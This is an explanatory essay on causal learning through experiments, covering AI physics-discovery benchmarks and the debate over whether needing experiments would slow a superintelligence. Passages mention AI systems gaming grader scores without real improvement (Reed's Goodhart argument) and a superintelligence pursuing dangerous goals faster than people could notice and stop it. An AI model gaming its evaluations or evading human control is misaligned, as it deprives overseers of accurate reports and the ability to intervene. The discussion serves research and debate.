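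Both groups judged the missile about equally well, and both mistakenly rated a useless missile more highly when mines blew up many tanks than when they blew up few. But those who had made the decisions judged the mines more accurately. The information about mines comes from trials without a missile, where only a mine can have caused an explosion, and the decision-makers could run such a trial whenever they wanted. A second experiment, with 18 students, suggested that making the decisions may help only in judging weak causes.

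Other studies disagree about whether choosing interventions helps people learn from them. Saito and Shimazaki describe a 2006 experiment in which Sobel and Kushnir found that people learned causal structure better from interventions they freely chose than from watching someone else's. However, *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) found that children did no worse without choosing and carrying out the interventions themselves.

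A perfect reasoner would draw the same conclusions from watching a replay of tests as from running them itself, provided it knew which values somebody had set. So intervening helps people partly because their attention and memory are limited, and a superintelligence might not need that help.

People are fairly good at choosing tests but not ideal. In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink had people work out causal systems through a series of interventions. The successful ones behaved as if they were maximizing expected information gain while forgetting much of the earlier evidence. They made up for the forgetting by staying close to the conclusions they had already stated. *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* found that people mix tests that discriminate between hypotheses with tests that merely try to confirm one. They relied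 more on confirmation under time pressure, and less when they noticed that it served them badly. *Active Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Time* (2023) reports that when events unfold continuously, people also time their interventions to keep the results simple enough to interpret.

### Learning to experiment from records

A learner that has only watched might still learn how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a small neural network only to imitate recordings of an expert program working on systems of five variables, A to E. Each system had its own causal graph. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then took the action that would raise a chosen variable the most.

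In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the network new systems in which D was a strong cause of E and asked it to raise E. The network ran its own experiments, found the new connection and scored close to the maximum. It chose the best action more often than simpler rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations.

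This is consistent with the theorems about observational equivalence. The recordings included interventions and their results, so they were not records of a system left alone. The network also did not have to infer the new graph from the recordings, because it could intervene on the new system. By watching, it learned a procedure that works on many graphs.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested a version of the network that could only observe each system before acting. It did much worse than the version that could experiment, though better than one that couldn't look at the system at all. The observing and experimenting networks had the same design, so their scores can be compared directly.

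In systems of ten variables, the network also learned to experiment on exactly the five that a cue showed to matter, even in combinations that the recordings had never included. But it needed recordings of many different graphs. The main recordings covered 1,277. With 428, the network did less well on new graphs, and with 195 it did poorly.

The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a word game, one of three features (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward, and the model could change an object's features to find out which. It saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features, then played a game in which the answer was the third. It usually succeeded if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did much worse if the experiments in the examples ended as soon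 as they revealed the answer, especially when the answer in the new game was texture, which none of those experiments had tested.

These systems were tiny, and Chinchilla is now several generations old. The result still undermines the argument that a model trained on text can't learn to do experiments.

### Altered laws of physics

More recent tests give language models a simulated laboratory and let them choose every experiment. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 laws of physics, for example by changing a square to a cube, so that a model cannot answer from memory. Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, making 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model might choose two masses and a distance and receive the force between them. If doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, the force is inversely proportional to the cube of the distance. In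 the harder settings, the model receives data only on the behaviour of a larger system, such as an orbit, and must use other laws it has been given to work out the hidden one.

An answer is correct if the formula has the right form, whatever the values of its constants. These are some of the scores without a tool for running code.

| Model | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
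| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 0% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 3% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 3% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 17% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 40% | 76% |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so OpenAI's best score rose from 48% to 76% in four months. All these models are now more than a year old.

Lack of data explains few of the failures. Zheng and colleagues proved that the tasks are solvable, and the models could ask for more measurements. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which don't reason at length before answering, did badly even when they ran more rounds of experiments than the stronger models. The clearest evidence comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which its developers built from the same base model and trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1 had much the same background knowledge and could run the same experiments, but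 it solved nearly five times as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.

Some failures came from ending the search too early. A tool for running code raised GPT-4.1's score from 6% to 19% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 51% to 41% and GPT-5's from 76% to 73%. Zheng and colleagues think weaker models used the tool for arithmetic they couldn't otherwise do, while stronger ones used it to fit a formula and then settled for one that was good enough. With the tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively", though the researchers describe this evidence as only suggestive.

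Measurement noise also reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%, even at a level of 0.0001. If that means errors of about one part in ten thousand, comparing measurements at one distance and at twice that distance would still give the exponent to within about 0.0002, which is enough to tell a square from a cube. So in simple cases, at least, the data would still have been enough to identify the law, but the model failed to work it out.

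NewtonBench provides less evidence about the gap between watching and intervening than its design might suggest. In the simplest tasks, a ready-made table with enough varied masses and distances would also determine the law, because every row would be the result of an experiment. Choosing the rows makes the pattern easier to see and requires fewer measurements, but it doesn't distinguish between hypotheses that the table couldn't.

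*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench also gives the model the relevant variables, and adds tasks in which a model has to recover the graph of a gene network. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) instead scores how well a model predicts the results of interventions it has not seen. This is closer to what an engineer needs, because a formula with the right form but a badly wrong constant would pass NewtonBench and still give useless predictions.

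Other new tests make the hidden rules harder to guess. Melchior, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds with altered laws of motion, some with invisible particles that behave like dark matter. A model proposes several rounds of experiments in each world. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places models in rooms with one altered law each, plus a control room with ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing. The control room can expose a model that reports altered laws even where there are none. *PhysGym* varies how much background knowledge the model receives, which could help distinguish what it learns through testing from its prior knowledge.

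### Albert's five worlds

ARIA built an AI system called Albert, in which a language model plays several roles. One role proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and a third runs the experiment. The researchers gave Albert up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds. Each world had about five rules unlike anything on Earth and three to six instruments.

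| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 | 2 |
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. These figures are generous because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize wrong rules, but it also gave no credit for partly correct rules.

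ARIA reported in June 2026 that scores had risen significantly over the previous six months. Its comparison starts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models in the NewtonBench results. The newer models' uneven scores suggest that they had not simply improved at every part of the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the causal world but missed three in chemistry, where GPT-5.5 missed none.

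GPT-5.5 used the available instruments to find the chemistry rules that Gemini 3.5 Flash missed, so Gemini must have run the wrong tests, stopped too soon or misread the results. The reason both models missed rules in ecology, physics and genetics is less clear. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check whether a better choice of tests would have revealed them.

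In a separate task, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and each experiment reduced its score. ARIA ran 50 attempts with each set-up. Letting Albert write its own programs, or keep notes on good strategies from earlier attempts, made surprisingly little difference, and the programs sometimes led to long debugging. As in NewtonBench, extra tools did not reliably make up for poor judgement about what to try next.

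ARIA did not test models that received a fixed set of measurements, so we can't tell from its scores how much Albert gained from choosing its own. The replay method from the minefield experiment would work here too. Researchers could give one model the complete log of another model's experiments, without the other model's conclusions, and count how many rules it found. Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two of the five chemistry rules through its own experiments. If it found all five from GPT-5.5's log, its original failure would have come from its choice of tests. If it still found only two, the problem would be its inference.

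## Whether the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence

Albert's experiments took only as long as a computer needed to simulate them. Real experiments are often much slower, since cells take hours or days to divide and a trial of a heart drug can take years. This matters in the debate about AI risk because people would have more time to notice what a superintelligence was doing and stop it if it had to wait for experimental results.

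Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. They answer the objection that the need for experiments would slow it down in an online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

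Suppose a research project takes people ten years, and they spend four of those years waiting for results.

| | Thinking | Waiting for experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| A mind 1,000 times faster | 2 days | 4 years | 4 years |
| The same mind with a tenth of the waiting | 2 days | 5 months | 5 months |

Faster thinking alone makes this project 2.5 times faster, while also cutting the waiting time makes it about 25 times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do both, and they list six ways to cut the waiting time.

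### Six ways to wait less

The simplest way to avoid an experiment is to think harder about old observations, which may already contain the answer. This helps when the obstacle is computation, as with the encrypted page, or when people have overlooked something in the records, as with the nurses who had just started hormones. It can't help when the rival explanations predict the same records, as with the two lamps. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. But the simulators rely on laws of motion that people established by experiment, and engineers often vary the simulated friction and weights at random because they don't know the real robot's exact values.

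A superintelligence could also look for a faster test that is just as reliable, but it would need a way to know that the test was reliable. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. A heart monitor could quickly show whether a drug suppressed them. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

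Many quick, unreliable tests can replace a slow, reliable one if their errors are independent. If each of 101 tests is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if mice respond to a drug differently from people, testing a thousand mice instead of a hundred won't correct that error, because every mouse shares it.

The suggestion to answer many questions in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards has better support. Randomizing half the variables at a time reduces the number of experiments needed for eight variables from seven to four. The results are harder to analyze, but a superintelligence would be good at analysis.

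Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building equipment that runs experiments faster, or getting many substances from one laboratory order. This saves the time people spend handling samples and sending instructions. It doesn't shorten the process under study, so even if a robot fills a thousand dishes in minutes, the cells in them take just as long to respond.

Finally, a superintelligence could take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever is right. Under observational equivalence, this can remove the need for an experiment to tell the guesses apart. For example, someone who wants both lamps lit can light each by hand, which works under all three models. But this approach fails when the guesses call for opposite actions, as when a drug may either save or kill the patient. It also requires one of the ten guesses to be right. The engineers of the NTS-2 satellite could switch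 their clock correction on or off, but they still watched the clock in orbit before deciding, so their design postponed the experiment and made a wrong guess easy to correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that clever people find ways round delays. It finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The saving in time was modest, but the cost of reading a genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 by around 2020, which is strong evidence that some tests can become very cheap. Cheaper sequencing didn't make new medicines cheap, however. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

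Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because testing is quick and easy, while people who build a probe think much harder before launch because they can't easily fix it afterward. This shows that people can replace some tests with thought when they have to. But probe builders also test parts on the ground, and they understand orbits far better than anyone understands a cell.

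### Kelly on "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly made the opposing case in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his website, The Technium. He uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Experiments on living things take time, he argues, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but checking the simulation takes as long as the real cell does. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

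Kelly is right about the waiting but underestimates what reading can achieve. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some articles linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, to unusually thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped patients with one form of the syndrome. A reasoner that could keep the whole literature in mind would probably find many more such connections. But reading gave Swanson only a good hypothesis, which still had to be tested in a trial.

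The claim about colliders is also too strong. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 by thought alone, although they couldn't predict its mass, and physicists didn't confirm that it existed until a collider produced it in 2012.

One of Kelly's examples of thinkism was a new superintelligence solving the protein-folding problem within hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from their chemical sequences, a task that could take a laboratory months or years for a single protein. It has replaced many experiments with computation, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out. A protein's shape also doesn't fully reveal what the protein does in a living cell.

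Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that extra intelligence brings decreasing returns because other factors limit progress. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists them: experiments take time, some data don't exist yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics can't be changed. Amodei still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into a decade or less, roughly a tenfold speed-up. Speeding up the ten-year project above by that much would require cutting the waiting from four years to one.

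A commenter in a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident these limits were unavoidable, since AI might put more intellectual work into a problem than humanity has ever put into any topic. Amodei's own account of biology gives this some support. He attributes the biggest advances to a few general tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, which help with many questions at once. If a superintelligence invented such tools early, later experiments would be faster and more informative, but it would still need experiments to get the tools working.

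### Success at the first attempt

People disagree most about an extreme case, in which a superintelligence designs microscopic machines out of unfamiliar molecules and they work the first time anyone builds them. In a forum debate about this scenario, a sceptic argued that the necessary data don't exist anywhere, and that someone would have to measure those particular molecules first, just as physicists need accelerators to learn what happens at high energies.

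The sceptic's opponent replied that the superintelligence would need only one working design, which it could build from the molecules that are easiest to predict. Engineers can't predict how water will swirl inside a pipe, but they can still make it come out of a tap. The sceptic accepted the example but said that a reliable transistor, unlike a pipe, takes a lot of experiments to design. The opponent leaned towards thinking that a single attempt could succeed, but would not bet on it at even odds.

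Others point out that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard and in principle already determine how molecules behave, so experiments on molecules mainly save computation. But they can save an enormous amount. In general, describing the exact quantum state of 300 particles with two states each takes 2^300 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Chemists use approximations, which work well for some molecules and badly for others. The laws also don't specify what exists, so nobody could work out from them what a dog is or which proteins its cells contain.

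The chance of success also depends on how many things have to go right. If a machine has 100 untested parts and each is 99% likely to work, the machine has a 37% chance of working. At 95% per part, the chance falls to 0.6%. Building ten different designs at once would raise the chance that at least one works from 37% to 99% if their failures were independent, but a single wrong assumption about chemistry could ruin all ten. An engineer who can test and replace each part doesn't need predictions nearly as accurate.

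### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems need practice as well as facts, in response to the idea that a company could automate AI research inside a data centre and soon have a system that is better than people at everything. Program code is the programmer's actual work, but the text available for most other jobs consists of descriptions and advice. Training on that text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Learning more efficiently from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.

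The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an isolated AI system to raise its scores on the company's tests without getting much better at the real task, and notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

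Research on human experts also suggests that feedback matters. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 1992 comparison of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots performed well, while stock brokers, court judges and clinical psychologists did badly. Forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right, while people in the second group often don't.

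Simulations could provide practice, but Reed thinks they can't supply some of the necessary data. For example, there is no record of what people will pay for a new product, because they haven't decided yet. Reed also doubts that an isolated system could develop a much better way of learning on the job, because it would have no varied set of real problems for comparing methods.

That last claim goes further than the evidence. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on recordings of many artificial systems, and it learned to experiment on new ones. Variety was essential, as Reed says, but a computer could generate it. It is unclear whether the same approach would work for running a company, because nobody knows how to write an accurate simulation of one. A system that had learned how to learn would still need some real practice there, though perhaps much less than a person does.

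### Pinball

Some things may stay unpredictable even with excellent data. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed forecasts work for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place.

AI Impacts, the research organisation that published their work, demonstrates the problem with a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R, and the gap between any two disks is at least L. Suppose that the ball's path is off by a small distance. The ball then hits the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different place, where the surface faces in a direction that differs by at least the error divided by R. Reflection doubles this difference in angle,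 and the two possible paths spread apart as the ball crosses the gap. By the next disk,

new error ≥ (2L ÷ R) × old error

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

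Better measurements extend the forecast only a little. A player who knows the starting position to a hundredth of a millimetre can predict the ball's path for only about five bounces. Measuring the position 100,000 times more precisely adds only seven more. Each bounce uses up about 2.3 bits of the player's information about the starting position, and clever reasoning can't replace those bits.

AI Impacts cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and calls an atom's width a limit in principle, which is a mistake for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would put the limit on prediction at roughly 22 bounces. The argument still holds, because nobody could make the disks that accurately and the ball would still become unpredictable within seconds.

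Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could often predict averages, as climate scientists do, even when it couldn't predict particular events. They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. But con artists manipulate people without predicting their exact behavior.

The usual reply is that an intelligent agent can choose plans that don't depend on the unpredictable parts. AI Impacts itself points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where they know what it will do. Similarly, people can build a roof without being able to predict next month's weather. An agent can also keep watching and correct its course. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to correct the error from one bounce at a time.

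Chaos is therefore mainly a problem for plans that need a long, exact forecast and can't be corrected along the way. Experiments help little with such plans, because launching the ball a thousand times doesn't show where the next launch will go. Sotala says that limits to prediction in general give no reason to think people are already close to those limits in most fields, and the same is true of chaos.

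### More ideas than tests

AI has recently advanced much faster in mathematics than in experimental biology. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, while biologists who predict what a protein does have to make it and test it in a living system. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

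Kelly would expect this contrast, but mathematics and biology also differ in other ways. Mathematical text contains the proofs themselves, and automatic checking lets an AI system practise on a huge number of problems. Drugs also take years to reach patients, so even if AI had greatly accelerated their discovery in 2026, few people would have benefited yet.

A survey of 637 British and American scientists provides more direct evidence. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for 25%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, though Hall notes the scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users.

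Discovery can speed up even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have 100 ideas a year and test 80 of them. If AI helps it have 150 ideas and test 100, its backlog grows by 50 a year instead of 20, but it tests a quarter more ideas than before. The quality of the ideas also matters, and Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't measure it. Today's AI systems may be better at suggesting hypotheses than at ruling them out. A superintelligence would presumably be good at both, so its backlog might be much shorter.

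The later stages aren't all laboratory work either. Nearly a quarter of the scientists said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, as did almost a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Many also spent time checking what AI had produced. In computational fields they can do this on a computer, but in physical fields, according to Gamble, checking the output means running the experiment.

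Even so, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of academic ChatGPT users who responded to a survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who signed up for a research version of ChatGPT are likely to think well of it, and reading and writing made up more than half of their scientific use.

### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides agree that experiments take time and that reasoning can replace some of them. They disagree partly about how much can be learned from existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good enough reasoner to find many answers there, while Kelly and Reed think that much of the necessary data has never been collected. Researchers could test this by asking AI systems to predict the results of experiments that laboratories have finished but not published. If the predictions were nearly always right in some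 field, most further experiments of that kind would add little. The test would have to include new kinds of treatment, because a model could do well on familiar ones by predicting results similar to earlier ones.

Researchers also disagree about how quick and cheap tests can become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities do. They complain that people who point out how long clinical trials take often don't go on to ask whether drug testing can be made faster.

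The first Covid vaccines show how much testing can be sped up. Moderna settled on its design within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, although vaccines had usually taken years to develop. Its main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and the first analysis could not be done until at least 53 of them had fallen ill. With ten times as many volunteers, reaching that point would have taken roughly a tenth as long. But a side effect that takes two years to appear can't be found within a month, however many volunteers there are.

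The third difference is how much a plan requires the planner to know. Kelly's examples are curing cancer and ending ageing, which require treatments that work inside a body that nobody designed and few people fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an agent that could choose its own route to its goal. It could prefer routes that rely on well-understood technology, or on software, where a test takes seconds. A superintelligence could therefore need many years to end ageing, as Kelly argues, and still be dangerous much sooner, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

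Such questions need a separate answer for each technology, and *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, argues that almost nobody is working these answers out. Forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become, but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, stating assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AI workers, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. It knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double the system in weeks.

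Epoch AI's best historical example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. The calculation uses the equation

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of around 4.5 kilometres per second, so by Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation a rocket needs a starting mass of about 12 tonnes for each tonne that escapes. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre per second, it would need some 73,000 tonnes. Tsiolkovsky could reject gunpowder without launching anything, because chemists had already measured how much heat different fuels release. But knowing the equation isn't enough to build a working engine. The German rocket that first reached space, in 1944, had failed in its first launches two years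 earlier.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples and that a full list of such forecasts might look worse. It also answers the objection that nobody can model a mind much smarter than their own by considering a billion AI workers, each as good as the best human experts. If these workers could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the two sides would at least have to say which further ability would make the difference.
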